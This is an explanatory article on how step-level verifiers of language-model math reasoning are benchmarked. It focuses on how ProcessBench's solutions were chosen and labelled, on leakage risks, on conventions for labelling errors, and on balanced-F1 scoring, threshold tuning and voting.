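# Benchmarks for Step-Level Verifiers of Language Model Reasoning

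## What a step-level verifier does and what a test of it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its solution step by step. A step-level verifier is a model that judges each step of such a solution. Developers use verifiers to choose among several solutions to the same problem, and to reward a model for sound steps during training. Both uses work poorly if the verifier misses errors or flags many correct steps as wrong. Researchers therefore test verifiers on benchmarks, which are sets of solutions in which someone has already marked the wrong steps. These solutions are kept out of the verifier's training data. The model that wrote them is called the generator.

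Layout mostly determines what counts as a step. The generator puts line breaks in its text, and each stretch between breaks is one step. The short solution below, written as an illustration, has three steps. It answers a problem from *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The problem asks how many bolts of fiber a robe needs in total if it takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber.

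1. The robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber.
2. Half as much means one bolt less, so it takes 2 − 1 = 1 bolt of white fiber.
3. The total is 2 + 1 = 3 bolts.

The final answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. Halving and subtracting one happen to give the same result when the starting number is 2. With 6 bolts of blue fiber, the same reasoning would give 5 bolts of white instead of 3. A program that compares only the final answer with an answer key would give this solution full marks.

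Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common enough to matter. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, report that 14.0% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems in the best earlier work contained at least one wrong step. Their own best system reduced the share to 3.4%. The share can be much higher on harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts check right-answer solutions from twelve open models. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. For those twelve models, a right answer to a very hard problem was weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, though newer models may do better.

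### The kinds of verifier

Every verifier takes a problem and a solution as input. Verifiers differ in how they are trained and what they output. The table shows these differences, using made-up outputs for the robe solution.

| Model | Training for the task | Output for the robe solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Labels for whole solutions | 0.95 |
| Discriminative process reward model (PRM) | Labels for steps | 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 |
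| Generative PRM | Labels for steps | A written check of each step, each with a verdict |
| Prompted critic | None | A written critique that ends by naming step 2 |

Step-level verifiers are usually compared with the ORM, an older design that is not itself step-level. An ORM's training labels normally come from checking final answers, so the robe solution would be labelled correct. Such mislabelling is less harmful than it sounds, at least on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this effect may be specific to their dataset.

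A discriminative PRM gives one number per step and no reasons. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper from OpenAI, trained theirs to predict a single token (a word or piece of a word) at the end of each step, so that one pass over the text scores the whole solution. Training minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, summed over the K steps:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right]$$

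Here $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is labeled correct and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the model's score for that step, between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the scores are close to the labels. To get one score for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. For the scores in the table, the product is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.09, so a single bad step can give the whole solution a low score.

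A generative PRM writes out its check of a step before it gives a verdict. This takes more computation but leaves a reason that a person can read. A prompted critic does much the same, but it is a general-purpose model with no special training that is given the solution and asked to find the error. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, groups trained and prompted critics together as "generative reward models", but they need separate names when comparing small trained models with large general ones.

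### Where step labels come from

Both training and testing need step labels, and the oldest source of these is human annotators. Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to tie them to one route. The researchers mostly picked wrong-answer solutions that their best PRM at the time rated highly, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Only about 14% of the solutions end in a right answer.

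Human labels are expensive, so many groups use a language model as the judge instead. How far to trust the judge depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for systems that search documents before answering, took its labels from the model QwQ-32B, and a human audit of 50 solution attempts agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate audit, a frontier model (one of the most capable available) checked the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.12 for steps of intermediate reasoning. The paper attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a stretch of reasoning added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, but they are nearly all of the steps in mathematics.

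Monte Carlo labels need neither a person nor a judge, only a known final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate that, they cut a solution off after the step and had a second model, the completer, write N continuations from there. They then compared each continuation's final answer $a_j$ with the right answer $a^*$. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation gets there and 0 if none does. The soft label is the fraction that do:

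$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

Wang and colleagues sampled N = 8 continuations for each step. Suppose another attempt at the robe problem has as its second step "white fiber is double the blue, so 4 bolts". Seven of the eight continuations add 2 and 4 and end at 6, while one corrects the mistake and ends at 3, the right answer. The soft label is then 1/8, or 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. If all eight had ended at 6, both labels would be 0.

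The original step 2, "one bolt less", is plainly wrong, but the continuations need only the number 1 from it, which is right. All eight will probably end at 3, so the hard and soft labels would both be 1. The opposite failure occurs on hard problems, where a correct step can get a 0 because the completer is too weak to finish from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Monte Carlo label estimates future success, while a verifier is supposed to judge whether the present step is correct.

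Zhang and colleagues also measured how the labelling method affects the trained verifier. They had a language-model judge and the Monte Carlo method label the same 860,000 solutions, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels, and tested both on finding the first error. The PRM trained on the judge's labels had an average balanced F1 of 46.5, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels had 40.1. (Balanced F1 is high only if a verifier does well on both flawed and clean solutions.) A third PRM, trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, reached 56.5. The human-labelled data also used different problems and a different model to generate the solutions, so the labels alone don't explain that PRM's higher score. The comparison between the judge and Monte Carlo is cleaner. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which those two methods agreed about where the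 error was, about 40% of the data remained.

A newer source of step labels is software that checks formal logic. The method FoVer took its labels from two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), a later paper that builds on the proof checker Lean.

### What "held out" has to mean

A test is held out if the verifier could not have learned the answers in training. For exam-style benchmarks, that mainly means using new problems. In a test of verifiers, the solutions and the labels can also leak into the training data.

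Training and test problems can easily overlap by accident. MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, comes with 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of them into the training data for PRM800K and evaluated on the remaining 500, so a verifier trained on PRM800K may already have seen problems in a test that draws on MATH. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by dropping every PRM800K sample whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. Nobody can filter the web text in a model's original training as thoroughly, because a search for matching strings misses reworded copies of a problem. A verifier that has memorised the final answer can then identify many bad solutions without checking the reasoning. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, reduced that risk by taking problems from contests held in 2024 or later and by favouring open-ended ones, mostly proofs,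 which have no short answer to memorise.

Even when the problems in a test are new, the solutions can closely resemble those a PRM was trained on. The solutions in PRM800K all come from a single generator, and a PRM can learn that generator's habits of layout and error instead of learning to spot mistakes in general. Pandit and colleagues also point out that PRMBench was made by having a language model write errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have seen the originals.

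The easiest leak to overlook is a shared source of labels. If one judge model labels both the training set and the test set, a verifier scores higher by copying the judge's mistakes. With Monte Carlo labels in both sets, a verifier that accepts "one bolt less" would score as correct. Having people check the test labels remedies this, whatever produced the training labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on a PRM for writing software tests, describes a small check of this kind. The researchers set aside 150 examples that the PRM never trained on, reviewed all 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46. An error rate of 10% in test labels is large enough to obscure the difference between two good verifiers.

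Human labels are not necessarily independent either. For *AgentProcessBench*, a benchmark for models that use software tools, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators labels suggested by three language models and told them to verify each step themselves. The final labels matched the suggestions only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the models did not fundamentally bias the annotators. These figures rule out wholesale copying, but to rule out a weaker influence, some annotators would have to work without the suggestions.

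### Steps after the first error

Even careful human annotators have trouble labeling the steps that come after an error. Suppose step 2 of a solution finds x = 2 where the right value is 3, and step 3 says "so 2x + 1 = 5". One annotator will mark step 3 correct because it follows from step 2, and another will mark it wrong because 2x + 1 is actually 7. Benchmarks use three conventions for labeling such steps.

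The simplest approach is to stop labelling at the first error. ProcessBench requires only the earliest wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues use the case of x = 2 to explain why. Annotators for most of PRM800K also stopped at the first negative step. This avoids the argument over step 3 and saves labour, but it gives no credit for catching a second, unrelated mistake later in the solution. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted every later step as incorrect, because a label in their scheme indicates whether the steps so far are correct.

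Pandit and colleagues label every step and count a step as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. They reject "error carried forward", the practice in which examiners give marks for correct working from a wrong number. Step 3 is therefore wrong, but a later step that finds y from a separate equation would be judged on its own.

Fan and colleagues also count dependent steps as wrong, but only until the model explicitly corrects the error or moves on to a subtask that does not depend on it. If the model corrects x to 3 in step 4, the earlier error no longer makes later steps count as wrong. The rule suits tool-using agents, whose runs are long and often include a recovery. Under the labelling guide, a successful correction counts as a good step.

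A verifier that flags only step 2 gets a perfect score under the first convention but misses an error under the other two, so scores from benchmarks that use different conventions are not comparable.

### Step-labelled sets before ProcessBench

Several datasets already had step labels when ProcessBench appeared in late 2024, but each was too easy, too narrow or too small. For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people mark the first error, if any, in 2,999 solutions, 1,428 correct and 1,571 incorrect. The dataset is large and well balanced, but its problems are grade-school ones or variations on them, and one modest model, MetaMath-7B, wrote all the solutions. MathCheck-GSM, from Zhou and colleagues, has 516 cases for finding the wrong step, built from four versions each of 129 grade-school problems. GPT-4-Turbo deliberately wrote errors into all 516 solutions, so a verifier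 that rejects everything is not penalized for false alarms. Llama3-8B came close to rejecting everything on MR-GSM8K when prompted without examples, rejecting 98.3% of the incorrect solutions and accepting only 3.2% of the correct ones. *MR-Ben* (2024) covers more subjects, with 5,975 questions in areas such as physics, chemistry, logic and coding, though Pandit and colleagues still class its questions as easy. PRM800K has a test set with harder problems, but most of its solutions stop at the first error, which reveals where the error is. Zheng and colleagues count 90 complete solutions in it, all from one generator.

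## ProcessBench: how 3,400 solutions were chosen and labelled

Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, released ProcessBench in December 2024 as a larger and harder test than earlier sets. It contains 3,400 solutions, each labelled with the number of its earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Researchers still report scores on it two years later, and the reliability of those scores depends on how the solutions were chosen and labelled.

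### Choosing and formatting the solutions

ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to Olympiad level. ProcessBench has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other three datasets.

The solutions were generated by twelve open models, four from Meta's Llama family and eight from the Qwen team's own family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Only the GSM8K subset includes solutions from all twelve. A bug in the team's code left Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B out of the MATH subset. For the two Olympiad-level subsets, the team dropped four models with low accuracy.

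Some of these models put nearly every sentence in its own paragraph, and others run several stages of an argument together. So Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones without changing the text. In their example, a solution about the foci of an ellipse went from eleven short paragraphs, some of them just a formula, to four steps that each finish a stage of the argument. Qwen altered the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer changed. The remaining changes do little harm, because the annotators and the verifiers both read the reformatted version.

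The same Qwen model also compared each final answer with the dataset's reference answer. The team used these comparisons to balance the benchmark, so that half the solutions in each subset reach the right answer. They also spread the sample across generators to keep the weakest and strongest from dominating.

### From problem to label: the cos 568° item

One item from the MATH subset asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote the solution. After reformatting it has five steps, which ProcessBench numbers from 0:

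- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: So n = 28.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. Step 2 correctly states that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but derives the wrong formula from this. The symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), whereas cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The step's last equation is false because cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88. With the right formula, cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152.

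The label is 2, which means the third step because steps are numbered from 0. Step 3 is true on its own, and step 4 is wrong only because of step 2, but the annotators did not have to judge either. The item also records that the final answer is wrong and which model wrote the solution.

### The annotation rule

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination and completed a tutorial. Their guide listed four kinds of error: mathematical, logical, conceptual, and completeness. Completeness errors were missing conditions or justifications that affected the validity of the solution. Annotators could also rely on their own judgement, and they did not record which kind of error they had found.

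Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. If no label had three votes after five experts, the team discarded the solution. Two experts who both saw an error but placed it one step apart counted as disagreeing.

The team also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the experts found no error. These were fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at Olympiad level. Overall, the team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, so the experts must have labelled roughly 4,900 to produce the final 3,400.

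The table shows how quickly the experts agreed on the solutions that survived.

| Subset | Solutions with an error: first three agreed | Solutions with an error: needed five | Clean solutions: first three agreed | Clean solutions: needed five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

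Agreement is higher on clean solutions partly because there is only one label for a clean solution, while an error could be at any of several steps. In both groups, agreement falls as difficulty rises. Weighted by group size, these figures imply that the first three experts agreed on about 2,240 of the 3,400 solutions. If discarded solutions are included, they agreed on a little under half of everything they labelled. About 530 of the published labels, or 15%, needed all five experts, with two of them disagreeing with the final label.

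Experts have had similar trouble with physics solutions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators look for the first false step in 18 solutions by frontier models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when choices one step apart were counted as matching. Much of the disagreement in ProcessBench may also be about where an error starts rather than whether there is one, though Zheng and colleagues do not publish the individual votes in their paper.

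### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench balanced each subset so that half the solutions have right answers, but the experts labelled far fewer than half as error-free. ProcessBench kept wrong-answer solutions only if they contained an error, so every error-free solution has a right answer. Subtracting the error-free solutions from those with right answers therefore gives the number that have a right answer but contain an error. For Omni-MATH, that is 500 − 241 = 259.

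| Subset | Right-answer solutions | Clean | With an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 193 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 406 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 339 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 241 | 259 | 51.8% |

Of the 1,700 solutions with a correct final answer, 521 contain an error. These 521 make up almost a quarter of all the solutions with errors in ProcessBench, and about a third of those in the Omni-MATH subset. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of correct-answer solutions with an error rose with problem difficulty for every generator, and that no generator was much worse than the rest.

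The rise from 3.5% to 51.8% is too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact figure for Omni-MATH is less certain. It depends on the Qwen model's judgments of final answers, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe any human check of them. If the model marked a wrong answer correct, the experts would find an error in the solution, and the solution would be counted among the 259. Olympiad answers can be hard for a program to compare. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) tested two other automatic checkers on a cleaned version of Omni-MATH and found that they disagreed more often as the problems got harder. In a human audit of their disagreements on clean questions, one of them, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time. Such mistakes could inflate the 51.8% somewhat, but they could hardly account for most of it unless the Qwen model was very poor at checking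 answers.

Newer models also reach right answers through wrong steps. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. This rate is well below the Omni-MATH figure, but the gap doesn't measure how much the models have improved, because the subject is different and the annotation rules were more lenient. A plausible claim without a proof did not count as an error.

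### What the discards removed

The discard rule makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes hard cases much faster than easy ones. Suppose each expert independently gives the right label with probability p, and the wrong labels never gather three votes. Asking up to five experts until three agree then keeps a solution with probability

$$P(\text{keep}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

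The rule keeps 99% of easy solutions with p = 0.9, but only 68% of hard ones with p = 0.6. Real experts are not independent, since the same passage can confuse all of them, but the rule would still discard more of the hard solutions than the easy ones.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may bias the benchmark, and add that these solutions may have been too hard for their annotators. They do not report a discard rate for each subset, but judging by the agreement figures, Omni-MATH probably lost the most. A verifier's score on ProcessBench therefore covers only errors that experts can agree about. The score would probably be lower on an unfiltered sample, though labelling one may not be possible. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, uses a looser rule that keeps more solutions. It discards a solution for disagreement only when three annotators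 give three different labels, so some of its labels rest on two votes. It lost about 15% of its solutions in all.

### The effect of showing reference solutions

Even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over Olympiad problems when they were unsure of the right approach, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the annotators the reference solutions and answers from the original datasets, but still told them to check the model's solution step by step. The PRM800K annotators had the final answers but no reference solutions.

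A reference answer helps most when the model's answer is wrong. In the cos 568° item, an expert who sees the reference answer of 152 knows that the solution contains a mistake. When the answers match, the expert gets no such warning. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect on eight language models acting as error checkers. When the models were given the correct answer, the share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong answers. It fell by 8 points in solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, though that drop could be due to chance. People may behave differently, and the ProcessBench experts had full worked solutions to compare against. But if a matching answer made them even slightly less careful, some of the solutions labelled clean contain errors that nobody noticed.

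The discard rule removes solutions with errors the experts missed only when the final answer is wrong, because the team then knows that an error exists. If the final answer is right, the solution stays in the benchmark labelled as error-free, and a verifier that finds the error loses credit for it. Strong verifiers have already had this problem on another dataset. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a manual review of proofs marked correct in IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded Olympiad proofs. The review found that most of the objections raised by GPT-5 mini or stronger models were to real and critical errors.

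### Whose solutions, and from when

Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions (69%). A Qwen model also checked the final answers and, in a separate pass, set the step boundaries. The ProcessBench team then tested its own PRM on the benchmark. It had fine-tuned this PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which wrote 397 of the test solutions. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProcessBench, later used the benchmark to test more PRMs.

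None of this is improper, and the labels come from people. Still, a verifier built on a Qwen model might judge solutions written in Qwen's style more accurately, or it might miss the kinds of mistakes that Qwen models themselves make. An OpenAI model, o1-mini, had the top score in the original paper, so any advantage for Qwen-based verifiers was not large enough to decide first place. It could matter more between two PRMs a few points apart. Because each item lists its generator, this can be checked by scoring the verifiers separately on the 1,066 solutions by Llama models and seeing whether the ranking changes.

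ProcessBench is also limited by its age. All twelve generators date from 2024, and their solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps. Fewer than a tenth of the solutions in any subset have 15 or more steps. Most errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the Olympiad-level sets. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can follow a long proof by a current model. Pandit and colleagues set out to test that ability with Hard2Verify.

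### Later checks of the data

There appears to be no published audit in which new experts relabel a sample of ProcessBench, but there are checks of datasets it draws on. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set, about 2% in all. The cleaned version of Omni-MATH in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* leaves out 247 of the original 4,428 problems (5.6%) as unsuited to checking by exact answer.

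Flawed problems matter because, as *MathDebugger* (2025) points out, ProcessBench assumes that the question itself is valid. The discard rule removes some of the affected solutions, because careful experts will find no error when the reference answer is wrong and the model's is right. But experts may instead trust the reference and mark a correct step as wrong. Language models are prone to this mistake. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a false answer as known to be correct, seven models flagged error-free solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning.

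Recent scores are another, indirect reason to audit the labels. *LeanPRM* tested three Claude models from 2026 on ProcessBench, and all three had an average balanced F1 between 84.5 and 84.9, slightly below what Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini in 2024. Differences in prompts and settings could explain this, or strong models may be losing points on items where the label is wrong or debatable.

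The rule about missing justifications is the most likely source of debatable labels. *LeanPRM* trains its verifiers to flag any unjustified step, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. At three successive points in one long training run, the verifier placed 158, 236 and then 379 of its flags before the step that the ProcessBench experts had marked. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in rules explains most of the 8.1-point deficit on ProcessBench of its 4-billion-parameter verifier relative to one trained on PRM800K. The rise in early flags fits that explanation but does not prove it, and the paper notes that an audit of those flags would settle the question.

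## Scoring the first error: F1, thresholds and repeated sampling

ProcessBench counts a verifier's answer as correct only if it exactly matches the experts' label. Evaluators must make several more choices to turn these answers into a published score, and some of these choices change the score by more than the gap between competing verifiers.

### Balanced F1

For each subset, Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of clean solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

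$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This is not the F1 of statistics textbooks, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a verifier that only has to say whether a solution is flawed, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that it flags. Neither counts the clean solutions that it rightly accepts. In the Omni-MATH subset, 759 of the 1,000 solutions are flawed, so a verifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 75.9%, a recall of 100% and an ordinary F1 of 86.3. Its balanced F1 would be 0, because b is 0. (PRMBench builds its PRMScore from ordinary F1s, so the two benchmarks' scores are not on the same scale.)

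The GSM8K subset has 207 flawed solutions and 193 clean ones. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K finds the right step in 110 of the flawed solutions (53.1%) and accepts 184 of the clean ones (95.3%):

$$F = \frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = 68.2$$

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model fine-tuned to make that PRM, does much worse as a prompted critic. It accepts all 193 clean solutions but finds only 32 of the 207 errors (15.5%), which gives a balanced F1 of 26.8. Its pooled accuracy is 56% (225 out of 400), only 8 points higher than that of a verifier that accepts everything. That verifier would be right on all 193 clean solutions, for a pooled accuracy of 48%, but it would find no errors, so its balanced F1 would be 0.

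Guessing does not score 50 on this scale either. Suppose a guesser picks at random among the n steps and "no error". It is right with probability 1/(n+1) on every solution, so its balanced F1 is about 17 for five-step solutions and 10 for nine-step ones. A slightly cleverer guesser accepts a solution with probability q and otherwise picks a step at random, so that a = (1−q)/n and b = q. The best choice of q is 1/(1+√n), which gives

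$$F = \frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

or about 19 for five steps and 12.5 for nine. Some published scores are lower than this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 1.6 on Omni-MATH, because it accepts only 2 of the 241 clean solutions.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so improving the lower one raises the score most. When accuracy is 53.1 on flawed solutions and 95.3 on clean ones, one more point on flawed solutions adds about 0.8 to the score, while one more point on clean solutions adds about 0.26. Most verifiers in the original paper are less accurate on flawed solutions.

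A verifier's behaviour can change a lot while its F1 stays almost the same. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives results for a baseline PRM and for versions from successive rounds of a new training method. On the MATH subset, the baseline finds 67.0% of the errors and accepts 91.1% of the clean solutions, while the third-round version finds 72.6% and accepts 82.0%. (The paper's column headings contradict its text, and these figures follow the text.) The balanced F1 only drops from 77.2 to 77.0, but the share of clean solutions wrongly flagged roughly doubles, from 8.9% to 18.0%. A developer who wants to throw out bad solutions might prefer the later version, while one who needs to keep good solutions would prefer the baseline.

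### From step scores to an answer

A prompted critic outputs a step number directly. A discriminative PRM outputs only a score for each step, so researchers have to turn the scores into an answer. They usually set a threshold τ and take the first step that scores below it. If no step scores below τ, the answer is −1.

Take the cos 568° solution, whose first wrong step is step 2, and suppose a PRM gives steps 0 to 4 the invented scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 first flags step 3, which is too late, while 0.6 correctly flags step 2 first. A threshold of 0.95 first flags step 1, which is too early, and 0.1 gives "no error". Raising the threshold can only add flags, which can reduce accuracy on clean solutions but never improve it. On flawed solutions, accuracy usually rises at first, then falls as the PRM starts to flag correct steps before the error.

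For PRMs that make a yes-or-no prediction about each step, Zheng and colleagues used that prediction directly. Two PRMs from Skywork output scores with no natural cut-off, so the team chose the threshold with the highest balanced F1 on ProcessBench's GSM8K subset and applied it to all four subsets. Tuning and testing on the same 400 GSM8K solutions inflates the GSM8K score, but probably only slightly, since they tuned only one number.

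A bigger concern is whether a threshold carries over to harder problems. Zheng and colleagues also tried the best threshold for each subset separately, which they describe as an upper bound. Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 rose from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH and from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench. Nearly all of the OlympiadBench gain came from accepting more of the error-free solutions (48.1% instead of 31.9%), because the threshold that suited grade-school problems was too strict for Olympiad ones. The choice of threshold doesn't explain why Skywork-PRM-7B was still far behind the PRM trained on PRM800K, which scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench.

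Researchers were still tuning on the benchmark in 2026. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) used the GSM8K subset to tune a threshold and to choose among three ways of scoring a step. One takes the change in the model's score from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one. The other two first compress the scores into the range from 0 to 1, then take the difference or the ratio. Nikulkov made the choice separately for each model he evaluated himself, including a rival method. This treats those models alike but gives all of them more chances to fit the subset's 400 solutions.

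Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, used the MATH subset instead. Their method trains a PRM from final answers alone, and one setting controls how far the training loss concentrates on the most suspicious steps. They tried twenty values of this setting, from 0.1 to 2.0, and kept the one with the best score on MATH. They also tuned thresholds on MATH for three rival PRMs with real-valued outputs, and the best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. They disclose this and explain that their training data has no true step labels to tune on. But the MATH score also counts towards the average they report. With their 7-billion-parameter base model, their method averages 40.2 and the best rival, PQM, 38.1. Without MATH, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, and PQM is ahead on both Olympiad-level subsets.

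Choosing the threshold on a separate development set avoids the problem. *LSR-Ben* picks a threshold for each scientific domain on that domain's development set, then scores the PRM on different solutions. This assumes that a user will have labelled examples from every domain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses one threshold per model on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning about images, chosen to maximise overall validation F1.

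Researchers can also do without a threshold. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a language-model judge that gives each step a probability of being correct, $p_t$. They work out how probable each position is as the place of the first error, and take the most probable one. For step j, this is the probability that step j is wrong and every earlier step is right:

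$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{t<j} p_t$$

The probability of "no error" is the product of all the $p_t$. If the invented scores for the cos 568° solution are treated as probabilities, the first error has probability 0.03, 0.07, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.17 of being at steps 0 to 4 respectively, and "no error" has probability 0.03. The most probable answer is step 2, which a threshold of 0.5 missed.

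The rule needs reliable probabilities, and on long solutions it can flag a step that the PRM scores as probably correct. If a PRM gives each of nine steps a 0.8 probability of being correct, the probability of no error is only 0.13, while the probability of an error at the first step is 0.20. The rule would therefore flag the first step.

F1 also depends on how a researcher computes the step score. An implicit PRM learns only from final answers and scores text by comparing the probabilities that two language models give it. The score can cover the whole solution so far or only the current step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tried both on ProcessBench, and scoring only the current step gave a higher balanced F1 for every method tested. The paper's own method came first either way, but the choice makes scores hard to compare between papers. Implicit PRMs average 25.4 with current-step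 scoring in that paper, 32.5 in one of Jia and colleagues' tests and 43.2 in Nikulkov's main table. Differences in base model and training data must explain part of that spread, and differences in scoring may explain some of the rest.

### Voting and greedy decoding

A discriminative PRM gives a solution the same scores on every run, but a prompted critic generates text, and its answer can vary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the critic's answer is essentially fixed. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and researchers can run the critic several times and take the most common answer.

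Zheng and colleagues sampled eight answers from each open model and took a vote. They used greedy decoding for GPT-4o and a single sampled answer for o1-mini, because they could not change o1-mini's sampling settings through OpenAI's interface. Their appendix gives greedy results for the open models, so voting and greedy decoding can be compared. The averages in the table cover all four subsets, and the pairs of accuracies are for OlympiadBench.

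| Model | Average F1, greedy | Average F1, eight votes | Flawed / clean, greedy | Flawed / clean, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 | 37.8 / 31.9 | 61.4 / 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 44.2 | 52.7 | 32.8 / 32.4 | 35.1 / 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 61.2 | 33.7 / 88.5 | 38.7 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.8 | 32.6 | 25.4 / 46.0 | 26.5 / 33.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 36.7 | 29.1 | 20.9 / 41.6 | 12.0 / 92.0 |

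QwQ-32B-Preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, gains 22 points when it votes over eight samples instead of using greedy decoding. That moves it from almost thirteen points below GPT-4o's greedy-decoding score of 61.9 to almost ten points above it.
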